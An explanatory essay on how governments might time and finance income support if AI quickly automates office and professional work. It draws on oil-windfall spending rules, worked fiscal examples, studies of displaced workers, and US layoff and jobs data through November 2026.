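# Timing Public Spending and Income Support During Fast Automation of Cognitive Work

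## Why the need for income support and the money to pay for it may come at different times

Income support is public cash for people whose earnings fall or stop. Governments fund most of it from current taxes, which works in ordinary times because only a small share of workers need help at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) could strain this arrangement if it takes over much office and professional work within a few years, because a great many people may then need support at the same time. The obvious source of money is the gain from AI, as higher output and profits eventually raise tax revenue. But a wage can stop within a week, while the added revenue may take years to arrive, go to another country's government, or never come. Such revenue would be a windfall, meaning a large gain in public revenue whose size, timing or permanence is uncertain. Countries that export oil or copper have argued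 for decades about how to spend windfalls.

### Cognitive work and the speed of the change

Cognitive work is work that produces information or decisions, such as drafting contracts, closing monthly accounts, answering complaints or writing software. People can do most of it at a screen, so forecasters often use the remote worker as a benchmark. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures for the end of the decade. In three of them, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, and in two of those three, most firms automate many such jobs from 2029 onwards. The Office wrote the scenarios to test policies, attaches no likelihood to any of them, and assumes that the British government does nothing in response.

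A fast transition is one that takes years, not decades. The speed of a transition matters as well as its size. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of American budget options, point out that when demand for a skill shrinks gradually, some workers retire, newcomers choose other fields, and firms lay off fewer people. Suppose 3,000 people retire each year from an occupation of 100,000. Employers who need 30,000 fewer people in ten years can get there by not replacing retirees, but if they need the same reduction in two years, they must lay off about 24,000.

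### What governments can pay

Most countries already have unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes the American version as temporarily replacing part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Details differ by state, but a typical worker gets about half their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Workers don't have to prove what caused the layoff, so the programme would cover layoffs caused by AI without any change in the law. It does little for people who need more than half a year to find work in a new field, and nothing for those who find it at much lower pay.

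Wage insurance fills part of that second gap. An American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $900 to $720 a week would have received $90 a week. The total could not exceed about $10,000, and people whose new jobs paid more than about $50,000 a year could not claim, which ruled out many professionals. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse, and workers who lost jobs after June 2022 cannot claim. The evidence on it is fairly good. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates that eligibility raised employment and earnings substantially in the short run.

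A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment that does not depend on losing a job. If everyone receives it, it is called a universal basic income and costs much more. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything apart from defence and interest.

A dividend also goes to everybody, but the government ties it to a particular source of revenue or to a fund's returns. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines targeted and universal support. Displaced workers would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time, and everyone would get a small "Digital Dividend" funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the dividend if jobs became scarce across the economy.

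Spending on unemployment insurance rises automatically when people lose jobs, whatever the state of public finances, while a dividend rises with the revenue that funds it. If a government relies on a dividend alone, people who lose work before that revenue arrives get little support.

### Deficit, debt ratio and real interest rate

The deficit is how much more a government spends in a year than it collects. In the first eleven months of the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the US federal government spent $6.8 trillion and collected $4.8 trillion, a deficit of $2.0 trillion, according to the official estimates in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Debt is the past borrowing that the government has not repaid. Because a larger economy can carry a larger debt, the debt ratio is measured as debt divided by a year's gross domestic product (GDP).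 The Congressional Budget Office, Congress's budget forecaster, expects this ratio to rise from 101 percent in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. A government that borrows at 4 percent while prices rise by 2.5 percent pays a real rate of 1.5 percent. Together with economic growth it determines what borrowing costs over time:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + p

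Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of the economy after inflation, and p is the deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP. Suppose government debt starts at 100 percent of GDP, r and g are both 2 percent, and the government borrows 1 percent of GDP a year for five years to support displaced workers. Debt reaches 105 percent of GDP. Suppose the government then stops borrowing for this purpose. Over the next five years, debt falls back to about 100 percent of GDP if growth rises to 3 percent, climbs to about 110 percent if the real interest rate rises to 3 percent instead, and stays at 105 percent if both rise. The last case is plausible, since the Congressional Budget Office expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount.

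### Four orders of events

People may need income support before the government has the money to pay for it, at the same time, or afterward. It is also possible that neither the need nor the money will arise. The British scenarios illustrate all four cases fairly well, although the Government Office for Science did not sort them this way.

#### Need before money

An office worker who earns $1,500 a week and is laid off needs support from the first missed paycheck. Unemployment insurance pays $750 a week, if the state's cap is that high, and stops after 26 weeks, for a total of $19,500. Over the same half-year, the government loses nearly $6,000 in payroll tax, at roughly 15 percent of the missing wages, and loses income tax as well.

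Suppose the company whose AI service replaced the worker spends $1 billion on servers this year and earns $200 million a year from them before counting that cost. If the tax law lets it deduct the whole purchase at once, it reports a loss of $800 million and owes no tax this year. It can carry the loss forward and subtract it from later profits, but American law lets a company cancel at most 80 percent of a year's taxable income this way. For the next five years, it therefore pays the 21 percent corporate rate on $40 million instead of $200 million, or $8.4 million a year instead of $42 million. It does not pay the full $42 million until year seven, long after the worker's benefit ran out in month seven. The deduction is legitimate because the servers are a real cost, and the rules mostly change when the company pays. If it buys more servers in year three, as a growing company would, full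 payment is delayed further.

Such deductions can reduce receipts substantially. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) reported that corporate income tax receipts had fallen by $22 billion, or 16 percent, over the first four months of the fiscal year, and attributed the fall to a 2025 act that allowed larger deductions for certain investments. The decline reached $58 billion after seven months, according to the *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), and $86 billion, or 24 percent, after nine, according to The Fiscal Times in *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). These figures are evidence about tax rules more than about AI. Individual income and payroll taxes together rose by $132 billion over the first seven months, so the totals did not show the loss of revenue from wages described in the worker's case.

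In the British scenario Transformation Economy, the need for income support rises before the money to pay for it arrives. Unemployment reaches recession levels by 2030, only half of the people whom AI replaces find new jobs, income tax on wages falls and welfare spending rises. Much of the profit goes abroad, so Britain could lack the money even later. An ordinary recession alone might cause the same problem. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, from AI Frontiers, cites research that puts up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses in the first year of recessions, when tax revenue also weakens.

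#### Money before need

In Augmented Growth, AI is just as capable as in Transformation Economy, but people stay involved in most tasks, firms mainly use AI to produce more, and unemployment holds steady. Wages rise quickly and the economy booms, so government revenue should rise before anyone needs much extra support. The Office warns that AI may not keep complementing workers through the 2030s. A government in this position has some years to save, much as an oil exporter does before its oil runs out.

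#### Both together

In Take-Off, growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom while unemployment rises above recession levels. The economy has the money when people need it, but the treasury may not, because the gains go increasingly to people who own assets. The Office expects that without economic reform, tax revenues could fall even as growth continues. The government will have the money for income support when people need it only if it has taxes in place that reach those gains.

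#### Neither

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI adds little to growth, and job losses stay mostly among junior staff in a few sectors. Dynan and colleagues also allow for small effects, citing work showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, through successive major technologies. If the effects are small, a government that had borrowed against the expected gain would have to repay the debt without it.

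Growth alone does not show whether a country's need for income support will come before the money to pay for it. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a European Union where output grows by 12 percent but the deficit widens by nearly 1 percent of value added, because governments there tax labour more heavily than capital. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) is more hopeful about the United States, where it estimates that an exceptional productivity gain could cut the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, though offsetting forces might cancel more than half of that reduction.

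### Who owns the gain

Oil and copper differ from AI in that a state with a valuable mineral usually owns it, or taxes it so heavily that the effect is similar. Alaska owns the land under its largest oil field and collects a royalty on the oil. Chile's government owns Codelco, one of the world's biggest copper producers. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and holds stakes in the fields. Nobody can move the deposit, and when the price rises, public revenue rises too, without a new law.

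Profits from AI belong to the firms that build or use it, and a government gets only what it collects through existing taxes or any shares it holds. Dynan and colleagues note that a tax on profits is already a kind of ownership stake. But companies can avoid some of this tax by shifting intellectual property, income and costs between countries, and digital companies may be especially good at this. Foreign ownership reduces revenue further. In Bastani and colleagues' model, income paid to foreign owners of capital escapes the consumption tax, and also the capital tax if countries tax capital income where the owner lives. Britain is an obvious example of these limits on revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes displaced British analysts and drafters who need a benefit while the income-tax base shrinks, and concludes that Britain can afford a retraining fund only to the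 extent that it taxes the rent (profit above an ordinary return) that automation creates.

The United States is better placed, because most of the leading AI firms are American, but it would also need new laws to claim more than it does now. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres, as Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Any tax aimed only at AI firms needs a definition of an AI firm, and Dynan and colleagues consider writing one a daunting problem. Owning shares avoids some of the leaks, and a later Congress would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate.

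One argument favors establishing a public claim on the gains from automation early, even if the spending comes late. Semafor quotes the proposer of an "AI Dividend" of direct payments, who wants to act now rather than claw the value back after a handful of companies have captured it. Dynan and colleagues also worry that if the gains go mainly to wealthy owners of capital, waiting for proof could close off some options, because those owners would have gained political power in the meantime.

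### Three precedents and five views

Governments have dealt before with revenue and spending needs that arrive at different times. Norway and Alaska put oil revenue into state-owned investment funds and follow rules on how much to spend each year. Chile budgets its copper revenue using an expert panel's estimate of the long-run price rather than the current market price. Countries that moved workers' pension contributions into individual accounts still owed pensions to everyone already retired, and had to finance the gap for decades.

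There are roughly five views on when governments should pay for the effects of AI. They could wait until the effects are clear and then target support at the people who have lost out. They could save first, building a fund and spending only its return. They could spend now, based on an independent estimate of how much of the revenue from AI will last. They could borrow to support people through the change and repay the debt out of later gains. Or they could legislate now and pay only when a threshold written into the law is met, such as unemployment staying above a set rate.

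## How much of an uncertain future gain to spend before it arrives

Saving first, spending on an independent estimate and borrowing ahead differ mainly in how much of the expected money a government spends before it arrives. Economists who study oil and mineral windfalls use two rules to mark the ends of this range. Under the permanent-income rule, the government spends the return on all its wealth, including the windfall from the day it hears of it. Under the bird-in-hand rule, it spends only the return on money already in the fund.

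### The two rules

The bird-in-hand rule uses two quantities, F and r. F is the fund, the public money already saved, and it is negative if the government owes more than it owns. The expected real return, r, is the yearly return above inflation that the fund is expected to earn over the long run. The permanent-income rule also uses V and p. V is the present value of the windfall, which is the sum the government would have to invest today at r to pay out the same amounts on the same dates. For example, at a return of 3 percent, a single payment of 5 due in ten years has a present value of 3.72, because 3.72 grows to 5 in that time. The probability that the windfall arrives at all is p.

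bird-in-hand spending = r × F

permanent-income spending = r × (F + pV)

Van der Ploeg and Venables (2017), in *Extractive revenues and government spending*, derive the permanent-income rule from the case of a country that discovers oil. The discovery raises the country's wealth by the present value of the oil, so it can immediately raise spending by that value times the world interest rate, r, and keep it there permanently, even if it sells the first barrel ten years later. It borrows until the oil flows, saves while it flows, and lives on the interest afterwards. The derivation assumes that the country can borrow as much as it likes at r and that its government discounts the future at the same rate. Van der Ploeg and Venables call both assumptions bold.

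The bird-in-hand rule uses the same formula but sets p to zero until the money arrives. Norway follows a version of this rule, and Chile's copper rule falls somewhere between it and the original formula.

The permanent-income rule can require a government to save most of a temporary gain. If a windfall shrinks by a constant percentage κ each year and the real return on savings is r, the government should save a share κ / (r + κ) of the revenue. For example, if AI profits came in a burst and competition then eroded them by 6 percent a year, a government earning a real return of 3 percent should save two thirds of what it collected from them.

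### An even chance of 5 percent of GDP

Suppose a country's GDP is 100 and stays there, the real return is 3 percent, and the government has neither savings nor debt. There is a 50 percent chance that AI will bring the treasury 5 a year forever, starting in year 11, and otherwise it will bring nothing. Everyone learns the outcome at the end of year 10.

A stream of 5 a year forever is worth 5 / 0.03 = 166.7 just before it begins. Ten years earlier it is worth 166.7 / 1.03¹⁰, so V is 124.0. Half of that is 62.0, and 3 percent of 62.0 is 1.86. Under the permanent-income rule, the government borrows and spends 1.86 a year, starting now. In an economy of $1 trillion, that would be $18.6 billion a year.

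Spending stays at 1.86 because the debt and the windfall's expected value grow by the same amount each year. At the start of year 2 the government owes 1.86, but the windfall is a year closer and pV has risen to 63.9, so F + pV is still 62.0. By the end of year 10 the debt, with interest, is about 21. If the gain then comes, the government collects 5 a year, pays 0.64 in interest and can spend 4.36 for ever. If it never comes, the government must find 0.64 a year from taxes or other programmes to keep the debt from growing. The average of 4.36 and minus 0.64 is 1.86, so the rule keeps expected spending level.

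A government that follows the bird-in-hand rule spends nothing for ten years. If the gain comes, it pays 5 a year into the fund and spends 3 percent of the balance, so its spending rises by 0.15 a year. Spending takes about 29 more years to reach 4.36.

| Rule | Outcome | Spending a year, years 1 to 10 | Debt after year 10 | Spending a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent-income | Gain comes | 1.86 | 21 | 4.36 |
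| Permanent-income | Gain never comes | 1.86 | 21 | Minus 0.64 (interest on the debt) |
| Bird-in-hand | Gain comes | 0 | 0 | 0 in year 11, then 0.15 more each year; 4.36 in about year 40 |
| Bird-in-hand | Gain never comes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bird-in-hand rule pays out slowly. Someone laid off at 45 in year 1 would be 84 by the time spending under it reached 4.36. A few years later it would pass 5, so people alive then would receive more each year than the windfall brings in. Over the first forty years, spending totals 65, against 149 under the permanent-income rule. But if the gain never comes, the permanent-income rule leaves later taxpayers to pay for support that other people received.

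The 1.86 depends more on the guess about how long AI revenue will last than on whether it arrives a decade late. If the 5 a year lasted only twenty years, the rule would allow 0.83. If the first payment came in year 21 instead of year 11, it would allow 1.38. With the original timing and a real return of 5 percent, it would allow 1.53.

Under the rule, spending must also change when the estimated probability of the gain changes. Suppose that after five years the chance of the gain falls from a half to a quarter. The government already owes about 10, and the rule now allows 0.78 a year, so it must cut the programme by more than half. Such a cut may be tolerable in a road budget, but it is very hard on people who live on the payments.

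The news will also not come as neatly as it does in the example. A government that could not tell whether the gain was late or absent, and kept spending 1.86 until year 20, would owe 50 and pay 1.50 a year in interest. In a real case, Malova and van der Ploeg calculated in *Consequences of Lower Oil Prices and Stranded Assets* that Russia would have to tighten its budget permanently by 4.6 percent of GDP to follow the permanent-income rule, and by another 0.9 points if it delayed for a decade. The bird-in-hand rule would have required even more tightening.

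Mirzoev and Zhu (2019), in *Rethinking Fiscal Policy in Oil-Exporting Countries*, conclude that under uncertainty the permanent-income rule does not ensure fairness between generations or sustainable finances, and that governments need a more prudent approach. The usual adjustment is to save a little more, though this doesn't always change the recommended level of spending by much.

### Saving more because the gain is uncertain

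The 1.86 treats a fall of 2.5 in yearly spending as exactly as bad as a rise of 2.5 is good. Most people would disagree, since the first cuts take away comforts and later ones take away rent. Precautionary saving is the extra saving that follows from this when future income is uncertain. Wills (2017), in *Leave the Volatility Fund Alone*, works it out for a country that expects oil revenue but cannot predict the price. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

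expected yearly rise in spending = (r − ρ) / a + ½ × a × v

Here ρ is the rate at which the government discounts future well-being, a measures how much it dislikes swings in spending, and v is the variance of the change in spending that the uncertain revenue causes. If r is higher than ρ, saving is worthwhile and spending should grow over time. The second part, ½ × a × v, is the prudence term, which is never negative and increases with v, so more uncertain revenue calls for faster expected growth in spending. With the same wealth to spend, the government must therefore start at a lower level.

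A risk-averse government dislikes swings, but it saves more because of them only if it is also prudent, meaning that each further cut hurts more than the last by a growing margin (the third derivative of its utility function is positive). In Wills's model, the parameter *a* measures both risk aversion and prudence. *Managing and Harnessing Volatile Oil Windfalls* (van den Bremer and van der Ploeg, 2013) uses a more common utility function, in which relative prudence equals relative risk aversion plus one.

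In the example, if r and ρ are equal, the first part of the formula disappears. All the uncertainty ends at once after year 10, when spending settles 2.5 above or 2.5 below its average, so v is 2.5² = 6.25. If the swing falls on people who together consume 10 percent of GDP and have a relative risk aversion of 2, a fairly ordinary value, then a is 2 / 10 = 0.2. The prudence term is ½ × 0.2 × 6.25, or about 0.63, so spending before the news should be that much below its average afterwards.

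Borrowing s a year for ten years leaves yearly interest of 0.344s, so average spending afterwards is 2.5 − 0.344s. Setting s + 0.63 equal to this gives s of about 1.4, down from 1.86 without precaution. The debt after ten years is then 16 instead of 21, and if the gain never arrives, the yearly interest is 0.48 instead of 0.64. The effect is the same as putting the chance of the gain at a little under 40 percent. Governments may do something like this anyway. In a related model, van der Ploeg finds that prudent governments deliberately underestimate uncertain oil reserves.

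The size of the adjustment depends heavily on who bears the risk. If the whole country shares it, a is 0.02 and the 1.86 falls only to 1.81. A government that could raise taxes broadly if the gain failed can therefore borrow nearly the full amount, but one that would have to cut payments to people who depend on them should borrow less.

Precaution matters more if AI could leave the treasury worse off than before, as it does in Bastani and colleagues' model of the European Union. Suppose there is an even chance of gaining 5 a year or losing 2 a year of existing tax revenue. The unadjusted rule still allows spending of 1.12 a year, but with a at 0.2, precaution reduces this to less than 0.3.

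Estimates of precautionary saving vary widely among resource exporters. *Current Account and Precautionary Savings for Exporters of Exhaustible Resources* (Bems and de Carvalho Filho, 2009) estimates it at 3.2 percent of GDP across its sample in 2006. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg find that the best buffer against oil prices is tiny for Ghana, larger for Norway and very large for Iraq. The best buffer is larger when the windfall lasts longer or makes up more of GDP. For most treasuries, AI revenue is still a small share of GDP, which suggests a modest buffer for now.

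Wills notes that before the money arrives, precaution may simply mean borrowing less. Afterwards it means building a fund. Wills would spend only the interest, because nobody knows when, or whether, the oil price will recover after a fall, and the country should assume that it is permanently poorer. Van der Ploeg and Venables would also use the fund to slow spending cuts after revenue falls. They are probably right about temporary setbacks, but a government seldom knows at the time whether a setback is temporary.

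Insurance can replace some of this saving. Mexico once paid $1.5 billion for options that guaranteed it a minimum oil price, and collected $8 billion when the price fell. A treasury can hardly buy such a contract on its future tax revenue from AI, but it could hold shares that would gain value if AI replaced many workers.

### Why economists advise poor countries to spend earlier

Other research finds both rules too slow for poor countries. *Harnessing Windfall Revenues* (Van der Ploeg and Venables, 2010) models a growing country that is short of capital. Its people will be richer in thirty years, so a dollar does more good now. Its households cannot borrow against their share of the windfall, so the government has to bring it forward for them through transfers or lower taxes. Because lenders charge the country more as its debt rises, it gains more from repaying debt and building roads than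 from owning foreign shares.

In their main simulation, the windfall equals 10 percent of long-run income, starts at once and lasts 18 years. Under the best policy, the government spends 68 percent of the first year's revenue on consumption, 21 percent on infrastructure and 11 percent on paying down debt, and it builds no permanent fund. The country reaches each level of income about 20 years sooner than it would have without the windfall. The permanent-income rule delivers 85 percent of the welfare gain from this policy, and the bird-in-hand rule delivers 72 percent. If the government can raise money only through taxes that discourage investment, these figures fall to 75 and 66 percent.

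The advice changes in a second simulation, where revenue starts 12 years after the discovery. The country should then raise spending by less than the permanent-income rule allows, because borrowing is expensive for a country already in debt and takes money away from infrastructure and private investment. The model also assumes that everyone knows the size and date of the windfall. So it supports spending quickly once revenue flows, but gives rather little support to borrowing heavily against a gain that may not come.

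Two of the reasons for early spending also apply to displaced workers in a rich country. A laid-off clerk cannot borrow against a future national dividend. And if AI raises growth, people in 2050 will be better off than the clerk is now. The 2017 paper by van der Ploeg and Venables weighs this in the usual way, by discounting future consumption at a rate of ρ + ηg, where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures aversion to inequality between generations. With ρ at 2 percent, η at 2 and growth at 3 percent, the rate is 8 percent, far above what most rich governments pay to borrow.

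Dynan and colleagues doubt that the theory clearly supports large deficits. Faster growth might also raise the return on investment, which is a reason to save more. Households that own shares may already be spending their expected gains, and nobody knows whether the country was saving too much or too little to begin with. They conclude that policymakers can't readily use this kind of analysis to set the deficit. It is more useful for deciding who should receive the money. A government can support people who have lost work by taxing those whose incomes have risen, without a larger deficit.

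### The value of waiting

Both formulas assume that a government can change its spending every year. In practice, starting a programme is much easier than ending one. Van der Ploeg and Venables cite estimates that resource exporters raised public spending by 93 cents for each extra dollar of resource revenue between 1974 and 1981, and by 50 cents between 2000 and 2005. They note that countries used to high spending find it difficult to cut back when the revenue runs out.

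Economists call the benefit of putting off a hard-to-undo decision until more is known its option value. To see how large it might be in the example, suppose a support programme, once created, lasts for ever. From year 11, its benefits exceed its costs by 1 a year if the gain comes, and fall short by 1 a year if it doesn't, because the taxes that pay for it then hurt more. The present value of 1 a year for ever from year 11 is 24.8. With even odds, a government that creates the programme now can expect an average net benefit of zero from those later years. A government that waits for the news creates the programme only if the gain comes, which is worth half of 24.8 on average, so the option value is 12.4.

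Waiting also has a drawback, because people lose work during those ten years. Let b be the programme's yearly benefit in the first decade, net of its cost. Ten yearly payments of 1 have a present value of 8.53, so waiting gives up 8.53b. Creating the permanent programme now is better than waiting only if 8.53b is more than 12.4, which means b must exceed 1.45.

A programme that expires after ten years brings in the 8.53b and keeps the option worth 12.4, so it beats the permanent programme whatever b is, and beats waiting whenever b is above zero. This assumes that it does expire. If there is an even chance that a later government extends it after the gain fails to arrive, the option loses half its value. The temporary programme then still beats the permanent one, but beats waiting only if b is above 0.73.

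The value of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If nobody could tell in year 10 whether the gain was coming, the option to wait would be worth nothing and people would have lost ten years of support. Dynan and colleagues point out that economic change is often understood slowly, because data take time to collect and analyse, and that legislators then need time to agree. They suggest starting some small programmes now, because a government could expand them faster than it could create new ones. They did not estimate the cost but think it might not be large, because trade and older technologies will keep displacing workers even if AI does not.

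### An order of commitments

Lead time (how long money takes to reach people after a decision) and reversibility together suggest an order for spending decisions. A government should decide early on programs that take a long time to build and are cheap to abandon, and late on programs that it can start quickly but cannot easily stop.

Early spending should go first to payment systems, because a legislature can approve a benefit in a week but an agency without accurate records cannot pay it. Dynan and colleagues note that American unemployment insurance leaves out some groups, such as gig workers, whose unemployment is difficult to define and measure. Its computer systems also need modernising, so that states can handle more claims with fewer errors and less fraud than in the COVID recession. If many people start losing work in year 3 and new systems take three years to build, a government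 that begins in year 3 cannot pay newly covered workers until year 6. If a government builds early and the job losses never come, it will have spent a fairly small sum on improving its unemployment system. Van der Ploeg and Venables similarly recommend that resource exporters first build the capacity to choose and manage projects, and hold the revenue abroad until they can spend it well.

Laws that give the public a share of the gain also belong at this early stage, because they take years to draft and defend in court, and because a tax on unusually high profits collects nothing if those profits never appear.

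Time-limited support comes next, as soon as people begin to lose work. Longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance fit here because each payment ends after a set period and the law can have an end date. But the period has to be long enough for people to rely on. Someone who starts a two-year nursing course needs to know that the payments will last two years, and a 62-year-old may need them until a pension begins. In the example, a cautious government should borrow at most about 1.4 a year against future gains from AI for this purpose. Anything above that should come from current taxes, which a government can justify on the ordinary grounds for unemployment insurance.

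Permanent entitlements come last, once the revenue has lasted for some years. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg advise oil exporters to avoid irreversible commitments that they could not keep if the price fell sharply. If a government promised 4.36 a year in guaranteed income on the day the gain came, and competition then halved the revenue to 2.5, it would have to borrow nearly 2 a year before interest or break the promise. Programmes can also become politically hard to cut. Dynan and colleagues observe that Americans regard Social Security and Medicare as benefits they have earned, which gives both programmes a protection that other benefits lack. That protection is a good reason to want such an entitlement, but it makes overestimating the revenue much more expensive.

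A permanent entitlement can safely start earlier if it is a dividend that rises and falls with the government's wealth. In a study of Alberta, van den Bremer and van der Ploeg recommend paying out a roughly constant share of the province's total wealth, including oil still in the ground, and saving extra in the first years. A more cautious government could count only its fund and pay out the return, so that it could never promise more than it had. In the example, this dividend would start at 0.15 in year 12 and reach 1.35 in year 20, so it could not replace the time-limited payments before then.

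## Waiting until the effects on work are clear

People who favour waiting expect it to show governments which jobs disappear and how quickly the people in them find other work. Meanwhile, unemployment insurance would keep paying people who are laid off, and Congress would add to it, or create something new, once it could see who had lost out.

### The argument for holding back

Much of the case for waiting rests on how badly people have predicted which workers a technology will hurt. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay in The Argument against programmes designed for AI alone, uses the example of a wage or training subsidy for radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Almost a decade later, American hospitals were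 still short of radiologists. The essay adds that Congress might fund help for workers early in their careers and then find that mid-career workers needed it more.

Waiting also avoids arguments about what caused a layoff. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the lapsed trade programme that paid wage insurance, the Labor Department first had to find that trade had contributed to the layoff. Dynan and colleagues expect a similar link to be especially hard to establish for AI, because it affects so much of the economy at once. Suppose a bank closes a call centre after its customers have moved to an app, a chatbot has taken over simple questions and a merger has duplicated the staff. No official could say with confidence which of these cost a particular clerk the job, but unemployment insurance doesn't require that finding.

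Dynan and colleagues suggest a middle course in which wage insurance would cover workers who lose jobs to large structural changes but not to ordinary turnover. Evidence of a structural change might be a mass layoff, falling employment in the occupation, or a large drop in pay at the next job. A government can observe all of these, but only after the harm has begun.

Congress has acted late before and still reached many people. In June 2008, six months into a recession, it extended unemployment benefits, and by the end of 2009 people in the worst-hit states could claim them for up to 99 weeks. Late help like this works tolerably well when unemployment lasts a long time and the payments go through an existing programme.

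### American jobs data up to November 2026

The American job market at the end of 2026 combines low unemployment with very little hiring. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November, but the economy lost 6,000 jobs, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank, by about 178,000 people in the month and 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics concludes that the country is at or near full employment and has few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union calls the same report shockingly weak. The totals alone don't show which view is right, since retirement and lower immigration shrink a labour force just as discouragement does.

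Companies attribute only a small share of layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

The number of layoffs attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts of all kinds, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Companies attributed 28 percent of them, or about 21,000, to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). By then,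 consumer-goods makers and insurers were citing AI, as well as technology firms.

AI accounts for about a fifth of the job cuts announced for the year. Total cuts through November were 692,510, down 41 percent from the same months of 2025, although more than half of that drop came from government, which had cut far more jobs the year before.

These counts can err in both directions. A company that freezes hiring or lets a team shrink as people leave announces nothing, so Goldman's count of 208,000 misses those lost jobs. A company may also name AI when it is cutting jobs to pay for AI, or for some other reason. Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The monthly payroll total can't reveal a loss that small, because its margin of error is more than 100,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) first put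 October's gain at 165,000, and a month later the Bureau lowered its September and October figures by a combined 78,000.

California unemployment claims through May 2026 showed no sign of a surge from occupations exposed to AI, according to the California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026). The share of claims from exposed workers had not risen significantly since before the pandemic. However, claims had increased among exposed workers with college degrees, whose work current AI systems do best.

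Unemployment claims data miss people who never found a job. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, using payroll records, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg, who cites the study in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), notes that experienced workers show no comparable gap. The adjustment seems to come mainly through reduced hiring. This is a problem for anyone who would rely on unemployment insurance while waiting for clearer evidence, because graduates with no work history usually cannot claim it.

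Calm job figures may also be a poor guide to the next recession. Goldman thinks that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 15 million people, and that companies will probably put off the layoffs until a recession (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The bank expects the current low hiring and low firing to last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). If Goldman is right, a government that waits for evidence of job losses will get it rather suddenly. Although the data through November 2026 are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, they are weak evidence about 2028.

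### What displaced workers lose

The classic study of how layoffs affect earnings is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). It used quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to compare workers who left firms that were shedding a large part of their workforce with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers had all been at their firm for at least six years. Their earnings started to slip about three years before they left, dropped sharply when they left, and recovered only in part. Five years later, they were still earning about 25 percent less than they would have if they had kept their jobs.

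For the office worker on $1,500 a week in the first section, a 25 percent loss would be $19,500 a year. The worker's whole unemployment benefit is the same amount, so it would cover one year of a loss that lasts at least five. The Pennsylvania estimate is probably near the upper end, because it is based on long-serving workers, many in heavy industry, who lost their jobs around a deep recession.

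Telephone operators are a closer parallel to clerical work today. Between 1920 and 1940, when operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women, the telephone company AT&T replaced manual switchboards with mechanical ones in over half of its network. Cities switched at different dates, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that had switched with those that had not. They also traced individual operators from one census to the next. Later generations of young women were as likely to work as before, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew. But ten years later, women who had been operators were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or out of work.

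Autor and colleagues (2025) found much the same split in *Places versus People*, which uses American employment records from 2000 to 2019 to study competition from Chinese imports. After 2010, total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered, but almost entirely because young adults and immigrants took their first American jobs there, mostly in services such as health care and retail. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs, and former factory workers never fully made up their lost earnings. A government that watched only local job totals would have concluded around 2015 that the problem had ended without intervention.

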